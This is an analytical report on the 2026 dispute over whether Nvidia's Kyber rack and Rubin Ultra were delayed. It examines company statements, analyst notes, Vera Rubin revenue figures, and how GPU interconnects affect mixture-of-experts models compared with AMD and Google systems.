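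Most outlets reported Nvidia's statement as a denial. The headline on Tu's article ends "Nvidia denies rumor", and TechNews, from Taiwan, ran a similar headline, *SemiAnalysis 再爆 Kyber 延後，輝達否認* (2026). Li wrote that Nvidia had denied reports of a delay to the Kyber rack specifically, and LongPort wrote that Nvidia had "refuted" the claim. Mujtaba concluded that the Rubin Ultra rumours were "simply not true". XTB reported that Nvidia's representatives had given an assurance that development of the system was going to plan, a claim about engineering progress that goes well beyond the sentence other outlets quoted. Tom's Hardware, however, concluded that Nvidia had neither confirmed nor denied the report.

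People disagree about the sentence because some judge it by its context and others by its words. Reporters had asked Nvidia about a late rack, and someone who answers a question like that with "our roadmap is intact" would normally expect people to hear "no". Headline writers also needed a verb, and the Walter Bloomberg account had supplied "disputes" within minutes of the first reports, in the headline "NVIDIA DISPUTES SEMIANALYSIS DELAY REPORT".

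The sentence doesn't mention Kyber, the midplane or a year, though. Nvidia could have ruled out the delay almost as briefly by saying that Kyber NVL144 would ship in 2027, but it didn't, even when Tom's Hardware asked follow-up questions. This is some evidence that Nvidia was unwilling to commit to the date, but only weak evidence that the date had moved, because companies often decline to discuss unreleased products whether or not they are late.

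### The meetings in California

Morgan Stanley was hosting Nvidia that week for a non-deal roadshow, in which executives meet investors but sell no securities. Reportify's *Weekly* (2026) reproduces the opening of the bank's English note dated 13 July. In it, the bank confirms that it held "several meetings" with Huang, Kress and Toshiya Hari, Nvidia's head of investor relations, and mentions an earlier note about the meetings, from Friday 10 July. The opening is about investors' reactions and doesn't mention Kyber.

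The executives' comments on the rack come from Chinese-language reports of the analysis by Joseph Moore, who covers Nvidia for Morgan Stanley. The fullest report, 鲍's *英伟达路演* on Wallstreetcn, appeared on the evening of Sunday 12 July, according to a repost, 中财网's *黄仁勋亲赴大摩路演* (2026). IT之家's *黄仁勋：英伟达季度收入逼近千亿美元，Rubin Ultra架构未延期* (2026) and TechNews' *輝達破除 Rubin Ultra 延遲傳聞* (2026) followed on Monday morning. All of them appeared before Morgan Stanley sent out its 13 July note, so they must be based on Friday's note.

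According to 鲍, a rumour had circulated before the meetings that Rubin Ultra might not ship until 2028, and Huang denied it directly. Moore wrote that Rubin Ultra would still ship in 2027. He also wrote that Nvidia had changed some of the rack designs for Rubin systems and was replacing the original Kyber design with one he described as an architectural improvement, which might support a larger domain. The 800-volt power equipment and the optical links between racks were both on schedule, and the product timetable had not changed in substance.

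Rack design was a small part of the discussion, which may be why Moore's remarks on Kyber, as reported, leave out much that a customer would want to know. Most of 鲍's article is about demand, for example that AI labs account for about a fifth of it and that Nvidia expects roughly $20 billion from CPUs in the fiscal year.

### The denial was about the chip

Huang reportedly denied that Rubin Ultra would slip to 2028. That denial contradicts none of the five claims, because SemiAnalysis had reported a delay to the rack, not the chip.

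Huang may simply have been answering the question investors asked. Under the 2025 plan, a delay to the rack would also have delayed the chip, and some writers still assumed this in July 2026. Mujtaba described the rumour as a delay to Kyber racks with Rubin Ultra inside, then wrote that Rubin Ultra would ship in Kyber racks, without mentioning the Oberon version. An investor who had read something similar could easily have asked Huang whether Rubin Ultra was delayed.

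The denial was still useful to investors. Nvidia had given its most recent public date for the chip in March, and according to Moore, Huang stood by that date in July.

### The rack Nvidia was reportedly replacing

The remark about Kyber partly supports what SemiAnalysis had written. If Nvidia was replacing the original design, the rack Huang had shown in March would not ship in that form in 2027, and might never ship. The delay SemiAnalysis reported and the change of design Moore reportedly described could be the same decision.

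Neither 鲍 nor IT之家 gives a shipping date for the new rack, and most of the dispute depends on that date. If the replacement ships in 2027 with a domain larger than 72 packages, SemiAnalysis was right that the original Kyber would miss the year but wrong that customers would have nothing bigger than an Oberon rack. If it ships in 2028, the firm was right on both counts. The statement that the product timetable had not changed suggests 2027, but it follows a sentence about when Rubin Ultra would ship, so it could refer to the chip alone.

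It is also unclear how much Nvidia was changing. Nvidia had already rearranged Kyber once and kept the name, and SemiAnalysis had expected it to redo the March prototype for Rubin Ultra. "Replacing the original design" could mean another such revision, which would be routine. A larger domain suggests a more drastic change, since 144 packages was the rack's defining feature.

Even the meaning of "larger" is uncertain. 鲍's sentence reads most naturally as larger than the original Kyber, so more than 144 packages. IT之家 instead reports that the new design supports larger AI clusters. A cluster can be any number of racks on the conventional data-centre network, so Nvidia can make one larger without changing the rack. 鲍 is also less certain, writing that the new design might support the larger size, while IT之家 treats this as the design's purpose.

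Optical links are one way to build a larger domain without the midplane. On 15 July, Tom's Hardware suggested that the switch-to-switch optics planned for NVL576 could in theory join smaller groups of GPUs into a system of 144. It also warned that such a system might not match Kyber's layout, bandwidth or latency, and that the optics might not be mature enough to sell in volume.

In Kyber, a signal between any two GPUs passes through only one switch. If Nvidia instead joined two groups of 72 GPUs with optical links between their switches, a signal from one group to the other would have to pass through at least two. Each extra switch adds a delay, and Nvidia would need enough optical links to keep traffic between the groups from queuing. The reports of Moore's note don't show that Nvidia had chosen this approach.

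Moore reportedly said that the optical links between racks were on schedule. He may have meant the optical NVLink connections that NVL576 depends on, or links over the conventional network, for which Nvidia was already producing a switch with co-packaged optics. His remark contradicts SemiAnalysis's forecast for NVL576 only if he meant NVLink. Even then, it contradicts the forecast of a delay but not necessarily of low volume, because a system can be on schedule and still ship in small numbers.

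The remark about power is less ambiguous. According to Moore, the 800-volt equipment was on schedule, contrary to the third-hand report in June that it had slipped to 2028. This would matter to the companies that had been spending money on the switch to 800 volts, because it suggests that Nvidia's next rack would use 800-volt power whatever its internal layout.

### How much weight the note can bear

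These Chinese-language reports relay an analyst's English summary of private conversations, and details could have been lost at each step. 鲍 attributes the denial about Rubin Ultra to Huang, but the statement about Kyber only to Moore. Moore may have heard it from Huang, Kress or Hari, or put it together from several remarks. The description of the change as an optimisation, not a change to the roadmap, could have come from Nvidia, Moore or a reporter.

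IT之家's version adds little independent support, because IT之家 probably worked from 鲍's article or from a source they shared. The two articles cover the same subjects in much the same order. Both say that Moore left one customer unnamed, then add that the market widely believes it is Anthropic. That addition is a reporter's remark, not part of the bank's analysis.

Both accounts also report a forecast by Moore that Nvidia's revenue would grow by 82% in fiscal 2026. Nvidia's fiscal 2026 had already ended in January, so Moore was probably using calendar years or the bank's own labels, and the reporters didn't notice. This shows that neither account is reliable on every detail. But a similar confusion over "next year" would make little difference to the date for Rubin Ultra, because Nvidia's next fiscal year covers almost the same twelve months as calendar 2027.

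Moore also had reasons to be generous to Nvidia. Morgan Stanley rated the shares Overweight, meaning it expected them to outperform others in the sector, and named the company its top choice among chip makers. Banks also arrange these meetings as a service to their investor clients, so they benefit from good relations with the executives who attend. Moore would probably have given an upbeat account of Huang's denial whether or not the chip was on time.

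The news about the rack is somewhat more credible. Moore had no obvious reason to invent a change to a product that Nvidia had shown on stage four months earlier, especially in a week when the company was telling reporters that its roadmap was intact. Several investors had been in the meetings and could have corrected him, and Nvidia's investor relations staff would presumably read the note. He might still have misunderstood how large the change was, and the favourable description of it could easily have come from Nvidia.

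Investor meetings with Nvidia's executives are routine, though 鲍 may be right that the presence of senior executives was a sign that Nvidia wanted to answer doubts about its products. TipRanks' *Nvidia meetings highlight magnitude, length of runway, says Morgan Stanley* describes an earlier three-day roadshow with the same bank, also with Huang and Kress, at which investors heard that the launch of Blackwell was on schedule. Saleem's *JPMorgan's Big NVIDIA Update* reports that Harlan Sur, an analyst at another bank, learned of Vera Rubin's progress towards production at a group meeting with Hari. Nvidia had almost certainly agreed to the latest Morgan Stanley meetings before it knew about the report, because SemiAnalysis posted on a Sunday, the meetings took place in the following days, and a bank can hardly arrange several investor meetings with a chief executive that quickly.

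If Moore's account is right, it also helps explain the spokesperson's sentence of 6 July. Nvidia is unlikely to have decided to replace a rack between that Monday and Friday. It had probably already decided when the spokesperson wrote to reporters, so "our roadmap" probably meant either a plan that included the new rack or mainly the chips. It is then hard to believe that every original product was on its original date. The spokesperson may also not have known about the change, since press officers sometimes hear about design changes after engineers and suppliers do.

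### Why Nvidia may have said less in public

Companies can have ordinary reasons to tell reporters less than they tell investors, and none of the reports about the meetings suggests that Nvidia broke any disclosure rule. The simplest reason is that a spokesperson emailing many reporters at once usually sends one approved sentence, while investors in a meeting can ask what it means. An executive who wants to reassure them about the chip will probably have to say something about the rack.

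The new design may also have been unfinished. Nvidia usually presents hardware at its own conferences, with a name, a picture and figures. If it had announced in July that it was replacing Kyber, it would have had to describe the replacement, and customers planning buildings around 600-kilowatt racks would have immediately wanted its weight, dimensions and cooling requirements. If engineers had not settled those, a vague announcement would have worried customers without helping them plan, and competitors would have read it too.

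Nvidia may also have thought there was nothing to correct. Kress had told investors in May that the company's pace of annual product releases was unmatched, and by that standard the main promise is a new generation of chips each year. Rubin Ultra was still due in 2027, so executives could regard the choice of rack as a detail of how they would sell it, and could call the roadmap intact without meaning to mislead.

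## What did Huang deny in Tokyo, and did Vera Rubin ship in the volume he promised?

Huang flew to Japan the week after the California meetings. According to Nvidia's blog, he went first to Build-a-Claw, a developer gathering in Tokyo where he was not expected. Reporters probably asked him there about delays, since DIGITIMES reported that he answered at a developer event in the city on 15 July.

Bloomberg published Huang's answer, and other outlets repeated it. Huang said the reports were "not true" and then, as Tom's Hardware quotes him, "Vera Rubin is already in production. Giant amounts of production incoming." 杨's *黄仁勋回怼SemiAnalysis的产品延期论，称英伟达Vera Rubin将按计划向客户交付*, the fullest retelling of Bloomberg's story, adds in paraphrase that customers would get the systems on schedule. Huang gave no delivery date or quantity, as Webull's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Dismisses Vera Rubin Hardware Delay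 Report* also points out.

Little of this was new. In January, Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Rubin Chips Are on Track, Demand Is Strong* (2026) reported Huang as saying that the Rubin processors were in production and that customers would deploy them in the second half of the year.

### What the reporters had asked

None of these accounts includes the question Huang was answering. Tom's Hardware supplied the subject of his first sentence in square brackets, as "The reports about Vera Rubin delays are", while 杨 reports him saying only that "these reports" were untrue.

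The outlets also differ on which reports Huang was denying. 杨 ties the denial to SemiAnalysis's story about a hard-to-make circuit board. The Paper, a Shanghai news site, writes that Huang was rejecting reports of a delay to Nvidia's server architecture, and notes that SemiAnalysis had predicted 2028. But Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA CEO Rips Apart The "Chip Delay" Narrative*, writes that the question was about chip delays. The reporters in Tokyo most likely had SemiAnalysis in mind, because its posts had been the big Nvidia story of the previous ten days, but they may have asked only about "delays".

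If so, Huang's answer did not address SemiAnalysis's report. The report was about Kyber, but he replied with the name of the 2026 platform, whose Oberon racks don't use the Kyber midplane. Everything Huang said could be true and Kyber could still slip to 2028. Tom's Hardware wrote that day that he had not addressed the Kyber report, "or perhaps he wasn't asked".

The product names may have contributed to the confusion. Tom's Hardware and The Paper both call the 2027 chip "Vera Rubin Ultra", so a reporter could have said "Vera Rubin" and meant the later generation. But Huang must have meant the 2026 product when he said "already in production" in July, because in March he had described the Rubin Ultra design as only just on its way to the factory.

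The Miami Herald's *Nvidia's Rubin reassurance protects a much bigger AI bet* mistakenly treats the circuit board as a possible threat to the 2026 launch and discusses what a late Vera Rubin would cost Nvidia.

### The other delay report

On 14 July, the day before Huang spoke, however, John Vinh, who covers Nvidia for the investment bank KeyBanc, had published a report of a delay to Vera Rubin itself.

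According to Benzinga's *What Is Going On with NVIDIA Stock on Tuesday?*, Vinh wrote that the Vera Rubin ramp was slightly late because of a problem with the lid that carries heat away from the chip and delays in approving memory from the South Korean supplier SK Hynix. Webull's article combines the two problems, as if the lid were part of the memory. Vinh saw little risk to his revenue estimates and raised his price target for the shares from $310 to $330. Benzinga's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin Hardware Rollout May Be Slightly Delayed* (2026) describes his findings as feedback from Asia, where Nvidia's suppliers are. He also expected Rubin Ultra to begin contributing in late 2027, which matches what Nvidia was telling investors.

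KeyBanc had been revising its Vera Rubin forecasts since the spring:

| KeyBanc's forecast for 2026 | Rubin GPUs | Vera Rubin racks | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April | 2 million | 12,000–14,000 | |
| 6 April | 1.5 million | about 6,000 | slow approval of memory |
| Mid-May | 1.7–1.8 million | not reported | memory supply improving |
| 14 July | not reported | 5,000–6,000 | heat lid; SK Hynix memory |

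The April figures come from Zhitong's *KeyBanc* (2026) and the May figures from Moadel's *NVIDIA Price Target Lifted to $300 by KeyBanc* (2026). In April Vinh cut his GPU forecast by a quarter but his rack forecast by half or more. He can't have been counting the same thing in both forecasts, since 6,000 racks hold only 432,000 GPU packages. He may have been counting dies, or GPUs packaged in 2026 but delivered in finished racks the next year. In the second case, a delay of a few months would reduce the year's rack count much more than its chip count.

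By July, he expected Nvidia to ship 5,000 to 6,000 Vera Rubin racks that year, about one in fourteen of all the racks in his forecast. The July report therefore described a small further slip in a forecast that had already fallen far.

### The lid and the memory

A GPU package has a metal lid, or heat spreader, between the silicon and the liquid-cooled plate above it. A soft thermal interface material fills the tiny gaps so that heat can cross. Mujtaba mentions 1,800-watt and 2,300-watt versions of the Rubin GPU in the earlier article collecting rumours about the Rubin platforms. At 2,300 watts, a part that fits in the palm of a hand would draw about as much power as an electric kettle.

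Silicon, metal and the board underneath expand by different amounts as they heat up, so the package bends, which engineers call warpage. If it bends too much, the lid no longer presses evenly on the dies, and parts of them overheat. The solder joints below can also crack. According to rumours Mujtaba collected, Nvidia had planned a two-piece lid, which exceeded warpage limits when suppliers began building in volume, and was replacing it with a one-piece lid. According to the same rumours, Nvidia was also switching to a more conventional interface material because the original, a mix of indium and graphite, was unstable.

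None of this is official, but this sort of fault shows up late. A factory can hand-pick good packages for the first samples, but in volume production nearly every package has to be flat enough. Testing a redesigned lid then takes weeks.

The memory problem started in 2025, when Nvidia decided to seek faster memory for Rubin, which uses eight stacks of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory. SemiAnalysis wrote in February 2026 that Nvidia had asked memory makers for speeds well above the industry standard to catch up with AMD's competing MI450. TrendForce reported, in summaries carried by I-Connect007, that Nvidia was asking for 10 gigabits per second per pin, and later that it had raised the requirement to more than 11.

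Each HBM4 stack has 2,048 data pins, and the standard calls for 8 gigabits per second on each. Eight stacks at that speed would give

8 stacks × 2,048 pins × 8 gigabits per second ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 16.4 terabytes per second.

Nvidia was aiming for 22 terabytes per second, which needs about 10.7 gigabits per second on every pin, a third more than the standard. SemiAnalysis expected the first shipments to reach closer to 20 terabytes per second, or about 9.8 gigabits per second per pin.

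Before Nvidia uses a supplier's memory in volume, it tests whether the stacks reach the required speed inside a finished package without overheating or making errors, a process called qualification. A supplier that fails has to change its design or manufacturing and submit new samples. In April, according to Oninvest, Vinh blamed SK Hynix and "to a lesser extent Micron", but in July the reports of his note mention only SK Hynix. TrendForce had expected SK Hynix to be the largest HBM supplier in 2026, so the other suppliers would struggle to cover a delay there.

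Slow qualification limits how many GPUs Nvidia can build but doesn't stop production. According to Webull, Huang said in June that Vera Rubin was using memory from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. All three could be supplying some parts while one of them is behind on the volume Nvidia wanted.

### Which report the denial fits

Huang's answer fits KeyBanc's report better than SemiAnalysis's, because he and Vinh were both talking about the 2026 platform. But he may not have read Vinh's note, which was a day old, and most of the published accounts that explain what he was rejecting point to the circuit board.

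Vinh had written that the increase in output was running slightly late, not that production had failed to start. If Huang was replying to him, "Not true" contradicts that claim, but the two sentences that follow are consistent with a delay. They are also the only part of the answer that outsiders could later check.

Vinh had reason to be relaxed about the delay. Nvidia could ship more B300s, its Blackwell Ultra GPUs, in place of the R200, the ordinary Rubin GPU. The B300 uses an earlier generation of memory, so a shortage of HBM4 doesn't limit its production. Nvidia had also booked packaging capacity well ahead and could use it for whichever chip was ready.

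### What Nvidia had sold by October

Nvidia reported twice on Vera Rubin in the four months after Huang spoke. The August results covered the quarter that ended on 26 July, eleven days after his remarks. 苏 (2026), in *营收翻倍、数据中心暴涨117%，英伟达还能狂奔多久？*, reports that Nvidia said Vera Rubin was in full production and racks were running at cloud partners including CoreWeave and Google Cloud. But Nvidia attributed that quarter's growth in data-centre sales mainly to Blackwell Ultra. Kress told investors that every major cloud company had ordered Vera Rubin and that she expected it to ramp faster than any earlier Nvidia product.

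So there were working racks in August, but little sign yet that Nvidia was shipping them in giant amounts. Early machines at a partner may be samples or test systems, and Nvidia had been sending out samples since February.

The results for the next quarter, which ended on 25 October, are much better evidence. Nvidia announced on 17 November that Vera Rubin NVL72 "has shipped" and that data-centre revenue had reached $107.6 billion. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, attributes $20 billion of that data-centre revenue, or about 19%, to the new platform.

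That is a lot for a product's first quarter of volume sales. A year earlier, the whole company took in $57 billion in a quarter. Data-centre revenue had grown by $18.6 billion since July, and Vera Rubin accounted for all of that growth. Unless Vera Rubin already had substantial sales by July, revenue from the rest of the data-centre business fell slightly, from about $89 billion to $87.6 billion.

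The number of racks this represents is harder to estimate, partly because the platform also includes processors and networking that Nvidia can sell outside the NVL72 rack. On the August call, Nvidia put its opportunity at about $40 billion per gigawatt of Vera Rubin data centre capacity, so $20 billion would correspond to about half a gigawatt. Mujtaba's article on the Tokyo remarks describes a planned Japanese installation with 27,500 Rubin GPUs and 140 megawatts of capacity. At that ratio of GPUs to power, half a gigawatt would support roughly 98,000 GPUs, or nearly 1,400 racks.

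That estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, since it relies on a sales projection and one planned site being typical. It is well below the 5,000 to 6,000 racks Vinh forecast for the calendar year. But a little over two months remain, and sales are heaviest at the end of a ramp, so his forecast may turn out right.

Huang was right about the volume, since $20 billion in three months is a giant amount of a new product by any ordinary standard. He never put a number on "giant amounts", though, so no result could strictly have proved him wrong.

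### Whether it was on time

Nvidia also met the timetable Kress had given in May, which called for first production shipments in Q3 and a ramp in Q4. If she meant fiscal quarters, the first shipments came in Q3 as planned, and sales were already large before Q4.

Shipments almost certainly also started by the end of September, as the stricter calendar reading requires. If Nvidia had shipped nothing until 1 October, it would have had to sell all $20 billion of Vera Rubin in 25 days. Its entire data-centre business averaged about $1.2 billion a day, so the new platform would have made up around two thirds of data-centre sales in its first 25 days, which is very unlikely. A September start would also fit the "this fall" of the May press release.

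The most pessimistic rumours now look wrong. One timetable in Mujtaba's earlier article had mass production starting in September and racks ready by October. He labels it Rubin Ultra's, but the dates make sense only for the ordinary Rubin. If no racks had been ready before October, Nvidia could hardly have booked $20 billion by the 25th, unless it sold most of the parts to server makers before they finished the racks.

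That possibility matters because Nvidia often sells to manufacturers that assemble the racks for cloud companies, so it can book revenue well before an AI lab uses the hardware. The Miami Herald similarly warned in July that customers still needed power, cooling and networking before they could install what Nvidia produced. But The Information reported that executives at several cloud providers expected, from their first tests, that Vera Rubin racks would be much easier to install than the Grace Blackwell racks had been in 2025.

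The revenue figures don't show whether Vinh was right about a slight delay. Nvidia reports sales by 13-week quarter, so a product that starts shipping three weeks late can still start in the planned quarter. The delay would reduce that quarter's sales, but outsiders don't know how much Nvidia had planned to sell.

A delay could greatly reduce a quarter's revenue without investors noticing, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose weekly shipments start at zero and grow by the same amount each week. The total then rises with the square of the number of weeks, so ten weeks of shipments bring in (10/13)², or about 59%, of what thirteen weeks would. If Nvidia had planned on thirteen weeks and got ten, its $20 billion would have been $34 billion without the delay. Investors would see a record debut in either case, and they would see little of the gap in total revenue if Nvidia filled it with B300s,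 as Vinh expected.

The May timetable is also a lenient test of Vinh's earlier report, because he made his big cut in April, six weeks before Kress gave her dates, and she may already have allowed for the slow memory. Some outsiders had expected sales sooner. According to Moadel, KeyBanc thought in May that Nvidia's outlook would include $3 billion to $4 billion of initial Rubin revenue, probably for the quarter ending in July. Wccftech, relaying a report in Taiwan's *Economic Daily*, described a plan to begin shipping to American cloud companies in July. Zuhair, in *NVIDIA's Next-Gen Rubin AI Servers to Ship to Customers by August*, reported that the supplier Quanta expected shipments by the third quarter, but in modest early volumes.

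If any of those were Nvidia's internal dates, the product may have slipped by some weeks and still met every date the company had given publicly. Nvidia's suppliers and customers with contractual delivery dates would know whether it had slipped.

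## How much does it matter if the chip is on time and the rack is late?

Nvidia's July assurances were firmest about chips. If SemiAnalysis was right about the racks, customers could buy Rubin Ultra on time but only in NVLink domains of 72 packages. Tom's Hardware expected that limit to last until sometime in 2028.

Those customers would not get slower links. Kyber's new generation of NVLink connects more GPUs but keeps the 2026 speed of 3.6 terabytes per second, according to Tom's Hardware. A customer who wanted 144 packages could still have them in two cabinets instead of one, but the two halves could communicate only over the ordinary data-centre network. How much that reduces performance depends on the AI model.

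### Why some models need every GPU to reach every other

Many of the largest AI models are mixtures of experts. Each layer of such a model contains many smaller neural networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). The model can therefore be very large while running only a small part of its network for each token.

The experts still take up memory, so engineers spread them over many GPUs. At each layer, the router picks a new set of experts for the token, the GPU handling the token sends its data to the GPUs that hold those experts, and those GPUs send back their results. Different tokens go to different experts, so at any moment every GPU may have data for every other one, a pattern engineers call all-to-all traffic. A model with 60 of these layers makes 120 transfers for each token it writes, one out and one back per layer, and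 no layer can start until the previous one has finished.

Nvidia designed NVLink partly for all-to-all exchanges between GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes circuits inside the NVLink switches that speed them up. According to StorageReview's *AMD MI455X and Helios*, NVLink was for two generations the only way to get top performance from models whose experts are spread across many GPUs.

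Labs may want to spread a model's experts across more GPUs than they need to fit the model in memory. To generate text, a GPU has to read its experts' parameters from memory at each step. If a layer has 288 experts, each GPU holds four of them in a group of 72 GPUs but only two in a group of 144. In the larger group, each GPU has less to read per step, and each expert processes tokens from twice as many users at once.

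### How much slower the ordinary network is

Nvidia's NVLink figure of 3.6 terabytes per second for each GPU adds both directions together, so a GPU can send 1.8 and receive 1.8. StorageReview's figure for the ordinary network, 1,600 gigabits per second for each Rubin GPU, counts only one direction. That equals 0.2 terabytes per second, so NVLink is nine times as fast. Comparing 3.6 with 0.2 gives a ratio of 18, which is double the correct figure.

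Suppose a model has its experts spread evenly over 144 GPUs, and each GPU has one gigabyte of token data to send out at some layer, also spread evenly. In a single 144-GPU domain, all of it travels over NVLink:

1 gigabyte ÷ 1.8 terabytes per second ≈ 0.56 milliseconds.

With two 72-GPU domains, half of the experts are in the other rack, so half of the data has to cross the ordinary network:

0.5 gigabytes ÷ 0.2 terabytes per second = 2.5 milliseconds.

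The half that stays on NVLink arrives in about 0.28 milliseconds, but the layer has to wait for the rest. The exchange therefore takes about 4.5 times as long as it would in Kyber. (Both sums ignore the small share of data that never leaves its own GPU, and assume that Rubin Ultra has the same network speeds as Rubin.)

The whole model slows down by less than that. If exchanges took up 20% of the time on Kyber, and nothing else changed, each step would take 70% longer on two Oberon racks. If exchanges took up 5%, each step would take about 18% longer. Engineers can also hide some of the delay by computing on one batch of tokens while another is in transit.

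They can also reduce the traffic. If each token uses eight experts, on average four are in the other rack, and the simple method sends four copies of the token across. A GPU can instead send one copy to a GPU in the other rack, which passes it on over NVLink. On the way back, the other rack can add up the four results and return one. This cuts the traffic between racks by about three quarters and the 2.5 milliseconds to roughly 0.6, close to the Kyber figure. So 4.5 is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

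Software can't remove the extra travel time as easily. If each of the 120 exchanges took five microseconds longer, a made-up but modest figure, every token would arrive 0.6 milliseconds later, a 6% slowdown for a service that writes a token every ten milliseconds. Someone running a large batch of documents overnight would probably not care.

### Which customers would notice

A late rack would most hurt companies that serve very large mixture-of-experts models to many people at high speed, or that train such models with experts spread over more than 72 GPUs. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), a technical review of Nvidia's current rack, also identifies large distributed jobs and mixture-of-experts models as the main beneficiaries of faster links between GPUs.

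A company whose model fits comfortably in one rack can run a separate copy in each, without sending token data between racks. Most models probably fit. Even if Rubin Ultra has only about half a terabyte of memory per package, as the reported two-die version would, 72 packages hold about 36 terabytes. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, needs half a terabyte. The company would lose the efficiency of spreading the model's experts across more packages, but the model would still run.

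Long conversations also depend less on the rack. For each new token, the model has to reread the data it keeps in memory about everything said so far. *Vera Rubin NVL72* lists this among the tasks for which memory bandwidth matters most.

The biggest training runs use far more GPUs than any rack holds, so they need the ordinary network with or without Kyber. Engineers try to keep the heaviest traffic within a domain and send only lighter traffic between domains, such as when they periodically combine the updates computed in different domains. Kyber would let them make the domains larger.

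For many customers, the reported cut to the chip could matter more than the late rack. Tom's Hardware had expected a Kyber rack to perform at least four times as well as a Vera Rubin NVL72, because Nvidia planned to double both the dies in each package and the packages in each rack. Without Kyber, customers don't get twice as many packages per rack. If Nvidia has also gone back to two dies per package, a Rubin Ultra NVL72 would have 144 dies, the same number as the rack Nvidia began selling in 2026. The chip could then arrive on time and still be much less of an improvement than Nvidia had promised.

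### What AMD and Google have announced

AMD, Nvidia's closest rival in GPUs, has so far only caught up with Oberon. Its 2026 rack, Helios, connects 72 GPUs at the same 3.6 terabytes per second each. Helios's ordinary network is faster than Nvidia's, at 2,400 gigabits per second per GPU, and would cut the 2.5 milliseconds in the example above to about 1.7.

In July 2026, AMD said its MI500 GPUs would come in 2027, in a rack called Helios 500, and its MI600 GPUs in 2028 (AMD, 2026). TBR's *AMD Enters the Execution Phase of its Full-stack AI Strategy* dates the MI600 rack, Helios 600, to 2028 as well. AMD executives said the MI500 would have a larger scale-up domain and use both copper and optical links, according to *AMD Helios Reaches Parity with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Burke, 2026). Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (2026) reports that chief executive Lisa Su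 predicted it would put AMD ahead in scale-up computing.

AMD has not said how many GPUs the domain will have. ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios Architecture Deep Dive* notes that the company disclosed no significant specifications for Helios 500, and expects the system late in 2027. The widely repeated figure of 256 comes from a leak that SemiAnalysis published in September 2025. Tom's Hardware reported at the time that the design filled three cabinets, with 128 GPUs in each of the outer two and the switches in the middle one. SemiAnalysis is also the source of the claim that Nvidia will be limited to 72 GPUs, so both figures in the comparison that puts AMD ahead come from the same firm.

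AMD could be late too. Burke warned that optical links at this scale would be harder to manufacture than anything AMD had shipped in volume. SemiAnalysis expected few of Nvidia's NVL576 systems for much the same reason.

The newest generation of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, has one version for training, the 8t, and one for running finished models, the 8i. StorageReview reports a domain of 9,600 chips for the 8t and 1,152 for the 8i. NAND Research lists both for late 2027, though that date is second-hand.

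| System | Expected | Chips in one domain | Route between two chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra NVL72 (Oberon) | 2027 | 72 | one switch |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra NVL144 (Kyber) | 2027 on Nvidia's March roadmap, 2028 according to SemiAnalysis | 144 | one switch |
| AMD Helios 500 | 2027 | up to 256, from a leak | not disclosed |
| Google TPU 8i | late 2027, according to NAND Research | 1,152 | up to about 7 hops |
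| Google TPU 8t | late 2027, according to NAND Research | 9,600 | through neighbouring chips |

The last column is the main reason not to rank these systems by size. In an Nvidia rack, as in today's Helios, data goes from any GPU to any other through one switch. The TPU 8t uses a 3D torus, a grid in which each chip connects directly to six neighbours and the opposite edges join up. Data for a distant chip has to pass through the chips in between.

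SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* gives the longest route in a torus of about a thousand chips as roughly 16 hops. An 8 × 8 × 16 grid fits that figure, and its average route is eight hops. Because each piece of data uses eight links on average, an all-to-all exchange gets at most an eighth of the chips' combined link speed. A torus works much better when chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours, which engineers can often arrange in training.

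Google gave the 8i a new layout, Boardfly, which cuts the longest route to about seven hops. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* says the company built it for the communication demands of reasoning models. Converge Digest reports up to 50% lower latency for all-to-all traffic. That makes the 8i a more serious rival to Kyber than the 8t for running mixture-of-experts models, though its domain is much smaller.

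Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs also differ in link bandwidth and computing speed. XPU.pub's *Google TPUv8* lists 19.2 terabits (2.4 terabytes) per second of scale-up bandwidth for each TPU. That is two thirds of Nvidia's figure if it counts both directions, or a third more than Nvidia's if it counts only one direction. StorageReview reports a total computing speed of 121 exaflops for 9,600 of the 8t chips, or about 12.6 petaflops each. A Rubin GPU has 35 petaflops at the same four-bit precision, so it would take almost three TPUs to match one on paper.

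Tom's Hardware cautioned that Helios matches Nvidia's rack in scale-up bandwidth on paper but might lose some of that speed in practice because its links run over Ethernet.

### Why some people thought the delay was minor

In Tu's article, sources at Nvidia's suppliers in Taiwan played down the effect on Nvidia and saw little risk to the global server supply chain. The manufacturers that assemble Nvidia's servers would have Oberon racks to build in the meantime. These sources know the business well, but they also have reason not to alarm customers or investors.

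Jordan Klein of Mizuho Securities' trading desk was more dismissive. In Zhitong Finance's *"The roadmap is intact!" NVIDIA quickly refutes rumors of delays* (2026), Klein calls the report a publicity stunt and pure noise, though the English is a translation and may not match Klein's exact words. Klein argued that investors had seen many such stories about manufacturing problems with new Nvidia products. That is advice about whether to trade on the news, and Klein offered no evidence about the midplane.

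Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told investors not to read too much into the rumours either, and suggested a delay might even help. Many American data centres are short of electricity, and late deliveries would give them more time to fix that. Kyber needs far more power per cabinet than Oberon, so some buyers might not have been ready for it in 2027 anyway.

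The best argument that a late rack matters little is that Nvidia can keep selling Oberon racks, as SemiAnalysis itself expected. A customer who wants 144 Rubin Ultra packages in 2027 can buy two Oberon racks, and Nvidia sells as many GPUs as before. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all signed up for Helios, which is also limited to 72 GPUs, so a domain of that size evidently doesn't deter the largest labs.

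### Why others thought it was serious

SemiAnalysis thought the delay would give AMD and Google a rare technical opening at the top of the market, The Next Web reports. Tom's Hardware agreed that both companies might have the more competitive scale-up systems in 2027 and 2028. The labs most likely to want a large scale-up domain are also the ones best placed to buy from AMD or Google instead. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to deploy up to two gigawatts of AMD's current GPUs, and XPU.pub names it as one of Google's TPU customers. Anthropic could therefore shift some of its next orders without turning to an unfamiliar supplier.

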